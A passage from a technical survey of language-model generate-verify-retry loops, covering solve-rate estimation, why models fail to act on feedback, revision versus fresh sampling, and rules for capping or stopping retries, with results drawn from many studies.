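and its mean is α/(α + β). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, gives another Beta distribution, with β + n in place of β, so the expected solve rate after n failures is

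α / (α + β + n)

The result depends heavily on how much the solve rate varies between tasks. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(0.3, 0.7) both have a mean of 0.3, but the first puts most tasks fairly near 0.3 and the second puts most of them near 0 or 1. After 12 failures, the expected solve rate is 13.6 percent under the first and 2.3 percent under the second. An engineer can estimate α and β by drawing several candidates for each task in a sample.

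The estimate shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero. A Beta distribution also can't represent an impossible task, because it gives no weight to a solve rate of exactly zero. One fix is to assume from the start that a share z of tasks is impossible. After n failures, the probability that a task is one of them is

z / (z + (1 − z) × m)

where m is the average of (1 − p)^n over the solvable tasks. In the divided set, this probability is 94 percent after three failures and above 99.99 percent after 12, though it never reaches 100. Few real workloads divide so cleanly, and a solvable task with a solve rate of 0.01 would fail 12 times in a row 89 percent of the time.

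Forecasts are too optimistic when they assume every task has some chance of passing. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two attempts of the larger GPT-5 run predicts that 81.7 percent of drafts would pass within five attempts, but 78.8 percent did. Iyengar found a similar problem with 175 software engineering systems, treating each system as one attempt at the same 500 issues. A Beta distribution's coverage predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.2 for a method that allowed some issues to have no chance of being solved.

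Without any assumption about other tasks, 12 failures rule out only solve rates above 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and 500 failures rule out only those above 0.6 percent. This is enough for most purposes, because a task with a solve rate of 0.1 percent needs 1,000 candidates on average and may not be worth that many attempts, even though the model can solve it.

A low first-try score is poor evidence of whether a model can produce a passing output with more attempts. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, reasoning models had 32 attempts at each of 50 base-7 arithmetic problems per setting. A 1.5B model got 8 percent of three-digit additions right on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32, but it solved none of the multiplications of seven or more digits in 32 attempts. For a 7B model, the share of multiplications still unsolved after 32 attempts rose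 sharply, from 6 percent with three-digit numbers to 74 percent with four-digit ones.

With thousands of tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98 percent of the problems in the MATH sample at least once, including most of those it almost never solved. Some of these late successes may be guesses, like those Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe found in their temperature experiments.

#### Failures that only look like inability

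It helps to read a few rejected outputs before giving up on a task, because the problem may be in another part of the loop. In one LiveCodeBench test in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, a 27B model put its program in the expected code block only about a quarter of the time. Programs in that format passed 63 percent of the time, and programs outside it never passed. With 50 attempts per task, the model failed 115 of 175 tasks, and on 93 of those it never produced a correctly formatted program. On BigCodeBench, using a better method to extract code from the same replies raised that model's single-try score from 9 to 27 percent.

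The classifier can also cause the failure by rejecting every correct candidate for a certain kind of task. Neither more attempts nor a better generator will fix this.

A third possibility is that no passing output exists. Suppose the loop requires a rewrite of a film review to keep every claim but read as positive. If the review contains only complaints, the two checks may contradict each other, and the operator then has to relax one of them.

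### Changing what the model can produce

If a correct output is among the candidates but the loop misses it, a better check can help. If none of the candidates is correct, the loop needs more candidates or a different way of producing them. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) counted the failures of each kind on the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, generated the patches, and language model judges chose among them without seeing the hidden tests.

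One attempt solved 67.0 percent of the issues. With eight attempts, 79.0 percent of the issues had at least one correct patch, and the judges chose a correct one for 76.4 percent. Of the 118 issues the system missed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight, so a perfect judge would have solved only the other 13. Generating eight more patches per issue raised the share with at least one correct patch to 79.2 percent, or one more issue. That suggests a real limit for this generator, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that the share of tasks with no success in a finite sample is only an upper bound on the share that are impossible.

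#### A different generator

Iyengar reports that only 26 of the 500 issues were left unsolved by all 175 systems submitted to the benchmark, so at least 79 of those 105 issues had been solved by some other system. This overstates what switching to one other system would gain, because 175 systems also make 175 attempts, and an engineer has to choose one system in advance.

Shared weaknesses are again a problem, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved the same 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5 percent of the time. A larger model is more likely to help, but the gains from size can stop. In the LiveCodeBench results, coverage was no higher at 32B than at 14B.

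Another option is to let the model reason for longer. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one that answers directly and one trained to reason at length first. With 50 tries on LiveCodeBench, the reasoning version solved 64.6 percent of the tasks and the direct version solved 52.6 percent. Coverage rose only from about 65 to 68 percent, so most of the gain came because correct programs were easier to pick out with the visible tests. The reasoning version took about 6.5 times as long.

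#### Training

Training can add abilities that the model lacks, but it needs a source of correct outputs. If every candidate for a task fails, reinforcement learning from the classifier's verdicts gets no signal from that task, because all the candidates receive the same reward. The correct examples then have to come from people, a stronger model or easier versions of the task.

The evidence here is indirect. With 50 tries per task, a 1.5B model trained on a larger model's reasoning solved 30.9 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks, slightly more than the 30.3 percent solved by the 3B Qwen coding model. It did worse than the 3B model on the easier benchmarks, at 71.7 against 77.5 percent on MBPP+ and 79.9 against 87.9 percent on HumanEval+. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The lower scores are still a reason to test a trained model on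 tasks it could solve before training.

#### Splitting the task

A task can be nearly impossible as a whole even if every part of it is easy. If a task has ten parts and the model gets each one right half the time, all ten are right in about one attempt in 1,000, so the model would write about 10,000 parts per success. If each part could be reliably checked as soon as it was finished, the model would repeat only the failed parts and write about 20 in total. Checking the parts separately doesn't produce a passing output if the model can't do one of them at all, but it does show which one.

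Errors in the check add up over the parts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that a loop with N steps and up to R attempts per step gets every step right with probability at least

[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

Here ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α is the largest share of accepted results that are wrong, both measured while all earlier steps are correct. (This α is unrelated to the Beta distribution.) With 100 steps, 12 attempts per step, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.0002, the loop succeeds at least 95.6 percent of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If α is 0.01 instead, the guaranteed success rate falls to 36 percent. Allowing more attempts per step can barely raise this rate, because it reduces only the chance that a step runs out of attempts.

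The experiments in the same paper don't test this guarantee. Eight reasoning models each received pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and had to solve both in one reply. On average, they succeeded 8 percent of the time with one try and 33 percent with up to 128 tries. When the models worked on the problems one after the other, they answered the second correctly for 56 percent of pairs, but the paper doesn't report how often they solved both. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is better evidence, but the model there already got most steps right, so the experiment shows a saving on tasks the model could already do, not a way to solve tasks it couldn't.

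Splitting is harder when the classifier can evaluate only a complete text. An engineer can sometimes divide the change instead of the text, as the readability controller does when it simplifies words in one round and sentences in another. This works only if the classifier's score shows progress before the text passes, because otherwise the loop has no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

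## When the model cannot act on the feedback

A model that can write a passing output may still fail to revise a rejected draft into one. Suppose a paragraph has to be exactly 100 words long and the draft has 104. The checker returns the count, the target and an instruction to remove four words. The next draft may have 97 words, or 104 again, even though any recent model should be able to delete four words. On such a task, coverage can be high while the pass rate of each revision stays near zero.

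When the feedback may be wrong or incomplete, it is hard to tell whether a failed revision is the fault of the feedback or the model. The experiments below mostly or entirely rule out faulty feedback as the cause.

### Revising with error-free feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used fixed programs as verifiers, which listed every remaining violation after each draft. They gave 19 models three families of writing tasks, with 480 tasks in each:

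- Exact length: reach a given word count, between 10 and 500, and keep three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical: include given words, or put them at given positions in the text or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: write a given number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or keeping every sentence within length limits.

Each model wrote a first draft and could revise it up to eight times, with its earlier drafts and the reports on them in the prompt. The loop stopped at the first draft that met every requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for nine of the models.

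| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.4 | 26.3 | 62.9 | 33.2 |
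| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Mean success ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 percent across models, so the strongest models hardly have this problem on tasks of this kind. Among the other models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on average than the 70B version and far better than Qwen3 32B.

Most of the failed runs would not have succeeded with a few more rounds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 of them to as many as 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 filled the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once.

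#### Starting from the same draft

Some models might have succeeded more often only because their first drafts were better. To test this, the researchers had different models revise identical drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama 3.1 8B | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama 3.1 8B | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
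|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points in the six comparisons, so its advantage came from revising, not from its first drafts. But each model kept its own prompt format, which may explain some of the difference.

#### How models respond to a requested change

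In another test, the researchers kept the text fixed and changed only the target length, so the verifier's feedback was to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Ten models each made a single edit per request. The researchers then plotted each model's median change in length against the requested change to get a *response curve*. A model that followed the feedback exactly would produce a straight line.

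Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90 percent of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47 percent of the time, and half of its edits left the word count unchanged. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from ten words fewer to twenty words more. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening a text and to add too little when lengthening one. These patterns were stable, since curves from 24 texts closely matched those from 48 new ones.

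A model can have a good response curve and still fail often in the loop. Gemma 2 9B's curve was fairly close to the ideal line, but the model solved only 29.6 percent of the exact-length tasks. The median can be close to the target even when individual attempts miss by a few words in either direction, and any miss fails an exact-length task. The curves also predicted poorly what models did in full runs. For six of the nine models tested, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

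The models do seem to represent the error internally. Just before the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the model without instruction training) wrote an edit, a simple classifier used the model's internal state to predict whether the draft was too long or too short, and was right 90 percent of the time. In a related test, the same model edited in the right direction only 25 percent of the time. The prompt states the error, so it is unsurprising that the internal state contains this information, and its presence doesn't show that the model uses it when writing.

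### Why loops stall

In most failed runs, the model exactly repeated a draft that the verifier had already rejected. This happened in 84.8 percent of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 78.7 percent on lexical tasks and 90.2 percent on compositional tasks. In about half to 70 percent of failed runs, depending on the task family, the last three drafts were identical. Identical drafts get the same verifier report, so the prompt changes only because the history grows.

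Repetition also predicted later failure. Among 6,274 exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four revisions were about 95 percent lower for a run that had only repeated itself than for one that had never repeated itself. This estimate adjusts for the model, the current error, the missing words and earlier progress.

That finding is an association, because the researchers didn't control which runs would repeat. An especially hard task could cause both the repetition and the failure, and the researchers adjusted only for factors they measured.

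To test one possible cause, they took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its report. The model, the draft, the feedback and the number of remaining rounds were the same, so differences between the continuations show the effect of removing the history.

| Exact-length runs | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
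|---|---|---|
| Increase in runs whose next draft was new | 42.2 points | 49.2 points |
| Increase in edits in the right direction | 32.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Final success with full history | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Final success without history | 21.7% | 8.3% |

Deleting the history stopped the repetition in many runs, but most still failed. Llama's success rate doubled from a low base, though there is some doubt about the gain because one of the two statistical tests gave p = 0.06. The experiment doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since the researchers changed the history rather than changing repetition directly.

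On lexical and compositional tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common, partly because of a quirk of the method. If the first revision is identical to the first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that produced the repeat. This happened in 209 runs, and the model repeated itself again in 199 of them. On sentence-length tasks, deleting the history lowered the rate at which Qwen3 14B escaped repetition by 31.7 points, but raised it by 13.0 points when these runs were excluded.

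*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found a possible reason why models fail to act on feedback, using six very small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call software tools, and the prompt included a failed call with its error message. When the models chose among four calls, the average probability they gave the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase came from having the failed call in the prompt, regardless of what the error message said.

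Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Retrying from a clean prompt led to even more repetition, because the models used greedy decoding. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. A revision loop could replace the failed draft in a similar way, but only if the model can work without the draft's text, which rules out small edits. The effect was weaker in the larger models, so it may not explain much about the 8B and 14B models above.

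### Critiques written with the answer in view

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use feedback across a wider range of tasks than word counts, including competition mathematics, science questions and trivia. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model being tested. The tested models were three Llama versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and each had up to ten rounds.

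Detailed critiques helped a lot. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off, usually after two to four rounds, below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below that level.

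The researchers used o4-mini to classify why the two Claude versions never solved some problems. It labeled 62.8 to 100 percent of these failures, depending on the task and version, as Claude not following sound feedback. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96 percent. The 100 percent figures include results on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so those results cover few failures.

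"Resistance" may also be too strong a word for some of these cases, because a model that accepts a critique but can't carry out the correction would look the same as one that resists it. No model got more than 20 percent of problems right in an unfamiliar form of five-digit multiplication, which looks more like a lack of ability than resistance.

In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution and repeated that answer after a vague critique hinting at another cereal. Historians usually trace that revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat, so the model may have been right.

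Models also failed when the feedback was easy to use. On multiple-choice questions, a model could find the answer just by never repeating a rejected option, but the models often kept choosing the same one or two rejected options.

It remains unclear why models resist feedback. Resistance was not related to the model's confidence in its first answer, how well known the subject was, or how many steps the problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests that switching to another model when one gets stuck could help, though the study didn't test this.

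### How capable the model has to be

*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from a stronger model with a model's own feedback. The task was to answer questions about two companies' financial reports, citing evidence and writing code for any calculations. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale from 3 to 15.

| Model | No revision | Own feedback | Feedback from Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
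| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The 3B model gained from the stronger model's feedback and the 1B model didn't, so Long and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough capacity to use outside feedback. (Their comparison of feedback sources seems to list the first two 1B scores one row out of place, so the table takes them from the main results.)

The evidence for a capacity threshold is weak. The 1B model did better with the 70B model's feedback than with its own, but no better than with no revision. The 3B model gained only half a point. It scored 8.9 without any feedback when it wrote the answer first and added the evidence and code in a second step, so changing the procedure helped more than revising.

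The results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) are consistent with the finding that weaker models make less use of feedback, although the paper reports that smaller models gain more from it. On naturally occurring faults in model responses, feedback raised the share that a small model fixed from 26 to 53 percent, and the share that a large model fixed from 70 to 89 percent. The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had much more left to fix. Feedback closed 36 percent of the small model's gap to fixing every fault, and 63 percent of the large model's.

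### Fresh candidates instead of revisions

Drawing fresh candidates can work even when the model can't use feedback, as long as it sometimes writes a passing output from the original prompt.

The most direct evidence comes from Yen and colleagues, who measured the share of requirements missed in a first answer that a later attempt met. On their domain-reasoning tasks, revising after a bare rejection gave no advantage over starting afresh each time. The best later attempt met 34.4 percent of the missed requirements with revision and 36.5 percent with fresh starts. Critiques written without the grading criteria also gave no advantage, at 36.8 percent, while critiques written with the criteria reached 73.8 percent.

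Whether revising after a rejection with no explanation works better than starting again depends on the model and the task. In programming, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher with such revisions than with the same number of fresh attempts, probably because it could work out why its code had failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 percentage points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program in 48 percent of its revisions.

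Revisions can fail even when the model acts on the feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 revisions from four of the benchmarks and found that 22 percent addressed none of the feedback and 44 percent addressed all of it. Many of the revisions that addressed all of it still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous draft met.

Across 26 pairings of models and benchmarks, a model's gain from fresh attempts was also almost uncorrelated with its gain from feedback (−0.08).

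#### What the exact-length results imply

The rest is inference, because Jiang, Liu and colleagues didn't compare revision with fresh drafts. Their first-draft success rates give a rough upper limit on how many tasks fresh drafts would solve. The third column shows the share that nine drafts would solve if every task were equally hard and each fresh draft passed as often as the first. The true shares would be lower, because tasks differ in difficulty. All figures are percentages of exact-length tasks.

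| Model | First draft | Nine fresh drafts, at most | One draft and eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 38 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 27 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 19 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 |

For the first three models, revision almost certainly beats fresh drafts on this task, even though Gemma fails most of the time. For the three Qwen models, fresh drafts might do as well or better. The smaller models wrote their first drafts with greedy decoding, and drafts sampled at a higher temperature could pass more often or less often.

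The case for fresh drafts is stronger when revision barely helps. Ministral 8B solved 28.1 percent of compositional tasks with its first draft and 28.8 percent after eight revisions. Eight fresh drafts would match that if they solved one in a hundred of the tasks the first draft failed.

Adding randomness to the revisions is probably not a substitute. On 60 exact-length tasks, Qwen3 14B solved 18.3 percent with greedy decoding and an average of 13.3 percent with sampling. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, raising the temperature each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers after each critique, discarding any that matched an earlier wrong answer, and submitting one of the rest at random worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. This multi-candidate form of revision relies on short final answers that a program can compare, whereas two rewrites of a film review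 can differ in wording and still share the fault that the classifier rejected.

These results may not transfer directly to a loop with a trained classifier. A label or score contains less information than a list of exact violations, so a model that can't act on "remove four words" seems unlikely to do better with "negative, 0.31". But a sentiment classifier accepts a wide range of texts, so a clumsy revision has a much better chance of passing it than of meeting an exact word count.

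## Deciding when to revise, start afresh or stop

After a rejection, the loop can revise the draft, draw one new candidate or several at once, hand the task to another model or a person, or stop. Most loops fix the kind of retry and the number allowed in advance. A loop can instead choose after every rejection, using each failure as evidence about the task.

### When one more attempt is worth its cost

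Let a be the probability that the next attempt produces a correct output that passes, and b the probability that it produces a wrong output that passes. If a correct output is worth V, a wrong one does harm L, and the attempt and its check cost C, then another attempt is worth making when

a × V − b × L > C

This assumes giving up is worth zero. If several kinds of attempt meet the condition, the loop should usually start with the one that has the highest ratio of *a* to cost.

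The risk of accepting a wrong output can be reason to stop retrying even when attempts cost nothing. Suppose a classifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 10 percent of wrong ones, and accepting a wrong output does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Another attempt then helps on average only if the solve rate is above 10 percent.

The same rule applies to handing a task over to a person. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes and a person can always finish the task, but doing so takes as many resources as generating 20 drafts. A passing draft saves those resources, so another draft is worth generating while its chance of passing is above 5 percent. The number of failures before the chance falls that low depends on how much solve rates vary between tasks. Both Beta distributions used earlier have an average solve rate of 0.3. The expected rate falls to 5 percent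 after 50 failures if most tasks have rates fairly near the average, but after only 5 if most have rates near 0 or 1.

Considering only the next attempt is enough in this example because every failure lowers the expected solve rate. With revisions, the pass rate can also rise, so a rule based only on the next attempt may stop the loop just before the feedback starts to help. It is safer to compare the chance of passing within the next few attempts with their expected total cost.

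### How gains shrink by round

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several programming tools with up to ten repairs after the first draft. The verifiers were compilers and tests, and the generators were Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-4o-mini. The table shows the average percentage increase in completed tasks from each repair. The last column compounds the published averages for repairs five to ten.

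| Tool | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repairs 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

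Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. That holds for every row, though the basic loop would still have lost about a tenth of its eventual successes if it had stopped after four.

A large first gain can be misleading, as the two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show. The versions differ mainly in whether the model receives the tests before its first draft or only as feedback afterwards, and their results converge in later rounds. Most of the 871 percent gain therefore comes from giving the model the tests, which the first prompt could have included.

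The stopping rule depends on the pass rate among tasks that are still failing, which these percentages don't measure. If an attempt raises the number of completed tasks from 90 to 91 out of 100, completions rise by only 1.1 percent, but the attempt has fixed one of the ten remaining failures.

We can estimate that rate from *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026), which tested an agent that edits and analyses photographs. One copy of Gemini planned the steps and another judged the result. Success was about 62 percent after one attempt, 70 after two, 75 after three and 79 after five. The second attempt therefore fixed about 21 percent of the remaining failures, the third 17 percent, and the fourth and fifth about 8 percent each. Later plans mostly repeated earlier ones with small changes in wording.

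Dixit's figures are not fully consistent. The paper says retries eventually fixed 25 to 33 percent of failures for every type of task, but a rise in the success rate from 62 to 79 percent means they fixed 45 percent. The same kind of model judge also decided both when to stop and what counted as success. For these reasons, the shape of the curve is more believable than the success rates it shows.

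### Why a cap from one setting may not suit another

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, allowed ten attempts per problem instead of three or five. In a trial on ten problems, the success rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, levelled off after the eighth attempt. This is weak evidence that eight is the right number, because little can be inferred about the pass rate from two rounds without a new success on so few problems.

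These results are better evidence that three attempts can be too few. The problems came from a set of 32 that the tested models had failed most often. In one calibration run, DeepSeek-R1 solved 69 percent of problems within ten attempts, and the median number of attempts was four, counting each unsolved problem as eleven. With a cap of three attempts, it would have solved at most half. The two models without explicit reasoning often levelled off after one or two rounds on the same problems.

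Kiecker and colleagues found that the choice of tool affected the curve more than the choice of model, while Zhang and Kothari found large differences between models. These results are compatible because Zhang and Kothari selected hard problems and compared reasoning models with models that don't reason at length. A cap chosen for one combination of tasks, feedback and model can therefore be far too low or too high for another.

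The chance that a revision succeeds also depends on the type of failure. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases. By that measure, the models fixed 83 percent of Python programs that crashed, about a third of those with wrong answers, and about a fifth of those that ran too slowly. A loop could allow more revisions for the kinds of rejection that revisions usually fix.

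In some systems, the tasks that still fail at the end are themselves faulty. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces training tasks for computer-using agents. One agent builds the starting and finished states of a task, and another writes a program to score them. If the states and the program don't fit together within five rounds, the pipeline rejects and logs the task. The developers chose not to raise the cap because they found that most tasks still failing by then had ambiguous or impossible instructions. Sending these back to the task-writing stage was more efficient than more rounds of repair. The paper gives no counts, but the reasoning applies to any loop whose tasks come from an imperfect source.

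To set a cap on rounds, an engineer can run a sample of tasks with a generous limit and calculate each round's pass rate among the tasks that had not yet passed. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 20 tasks reach a round and none passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Starting afresh when the draft stops changing

*Adaptive Replay Refinement*, from October 2026, replaces the fixed cap on revisions with a test of whether revising can still change anything. It samples four solutions to a problem at temperature 0.7 and revises each with greedy decoding, using a prompt that contains only the question and the current solution. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, every later revision would too, so the method keeps that solution's answer as one vote and samples a new solution in its place. When the compute budget runs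 out, it returns the most common answer.

The test for repetition is quick because the model can check many existing tokens in parallel. Confirming that a 512-token solution is unchanged takes 17 sequential steps, while writing it out again takes 513.

The main comparison was with plain majority voting, which uses the whole budget for independent solutions. At equal compute, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator, the two methods were equally accurate within noise on three of five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.6 percent). Majority voting did better on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. It collected about 97 votes per MATH500 problem, compared with 16 for the adaptive method, which used much of its compute for revisions. But the adaptive method was faster, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per problem on one graphics processor, compared with 176.5 seconds for majority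 voting.

When both methods had the same limit on sequential steps, which fixes the wait, they were again equally accurate on MATH500, but majority voting used less than half the compute. The adaptive method is faster when the amount of compute is fixed instead.

Replacing solutions with new ones added 3 to 6 points of accuracy, while revising the original four added at most 2.5. Without replacements, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.6 to 81.5 percent, although that version also used less than half of its available compute.

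Waiting for an exact repeat may also be too cautious. A simpler rule stopped revising once the final answer stayed the same, even if the wording had changed. It scored 2.2 points higher on OlympiadBench (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.2) and within one point on MATH500, though it needed more sequential steps. An exact-repeat rule can also miss a stalled revision. In one of Zhang and Kothari's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs for one problem, and all ten ran out of time. The code changed along the way, but nine of the ten passed exactly the same share of test cases. A loop with a scoring classifier could instead stop when the best score has not improved for two rounds, though none of these studies tested that rule.

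Whether revision is worth any compute depends on what the paper calls *net repair*, the share of revisions that turn a wrong answer into a correct one minus the share that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Across combinations of model and benchmark, net repair correlated at 0.76 with the adaptive method's advantage over majority voting. Where net repair was negative, majority voting beat the adaptive method by 8.7 points on average. An engineer needs labelled answers to measure net repair, but a small sample can show whether revision introduces more errors than it corrects.

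#### What a classifier would add

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* uses no external classifier and revises correct solutions as well as wrong ones. On MATH500, it corrected 663 wrong answers but made 357 correct ones wrong. A solution that stays unchanged after revision may still contain a mistake that the model failed to detect. With a classifier, the loop could return the first solution that passed, without revising it, and replace unchanged solutions only if the classifier had rejected them. It would no longer need a majority vote, but the classifier's precision would limit its accuracy.

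The repetition test still works with a classifier in the loop, as long as the classifier is deterministic and the prompt contains only the task, the latest draft and the feedback on it. The loop should compare each draft with all earlier ones, because under these conditions a return to any earlier draft starts an endless cycle. If the prompt includes the full history, or the temperature is above zero, a repeat no longer proves that the loop is stuck, but the experiments on exact word counts showed that it is still a bad sign.

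### Drawing more candidates only after a failure

Batches save time on hard tasks but waste candidates on easy ones. When a task's difficulty is unknown, the loop can draw one candidate first, then switch to batches if the classifier rejects it.

In a hypothetical workload, 80 percent of tasks have a pass rate of 0.8 and the rest have a pass rate of 0.05. The table gives averages with no limit on attempts.

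| Strategy | Candidates per task | Rounds per task |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Four per round | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| One, then four per round | 5.7 | 2.2 |

Starting with a single candidate removes most of the waste from batching and adds only 0.3 rounds.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. Their verifier, LiLaVe, is a set of decision trees that uses the generator's internal state at the last 16 tokens of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The classifier is trained separately, but engineers can use it only if they have access to the generator's internals.

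The system writes one answer at temperature 0 and returns it if LiLaVe's score is above a threshold. Otherwise it draws n more at temperature 1 and returns the most common one. If a share q of first answers scores too low, the system generates an average of 1 + q × n answers per question. With n = 16 and q = 0.3, that is 5.8 answers, compared with 17 if it always drew the extra ones. On the two mathematics datasets plotted, this conditional voting beat ordinary majority voting over a wide range of budgets, most clearly at the smaller ones. It doesn't check the answer chosen by vote, as a full verify-and-retry loop would.

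Piotrowski and colleagues also used the score to decide when to revise. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to correct every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the model changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Revising only low-scoring answers raised accuracy considerably on two of four datasets and slightly on the others. The best threshold differed between datasets, and they identified it from the same results that show the gain. An engineer would have to choose the threshold beforehand on separate data and would probably see a smaller gain.

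A natural extension is to draw more candidates when the first score is lower. In early experiments, lower scores went with more disagreement among later answers. But a very low score can also mean that the model can't do the task, in which case a larger batch only adds more failed attempts.

### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Unlike the choices described so far, which respond to one task at a time, Iyengar's SPLIT chooses settings for a whole workload before the work starts. From the labelled pilot, it estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier is wrong. It then lists the possible settings, such as which models to use, how many times to call a judge and how high to set the threshold. For each one, it calculates how many candidates the budget allows and predicts the success rate with the formula from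 the section on classifier errors, then picks the setting with the highest predicted rate.

The next table shows how many percentage points of success each rule lost compared with the best setting in hindsight, on tasks outside the pilot. The verifiers were language model judges.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always one judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
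| Always nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

SPLIT lost at most 0.62 points on programming problems checked with real unit tests. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on a mathematics benchmark with a simulated verifier, because small budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

SPLIT came this close even though its forecasts were inaccurate. On that mathematics benchmark, its largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54. The planner only has to rank the settings correctly, and an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the ranking.

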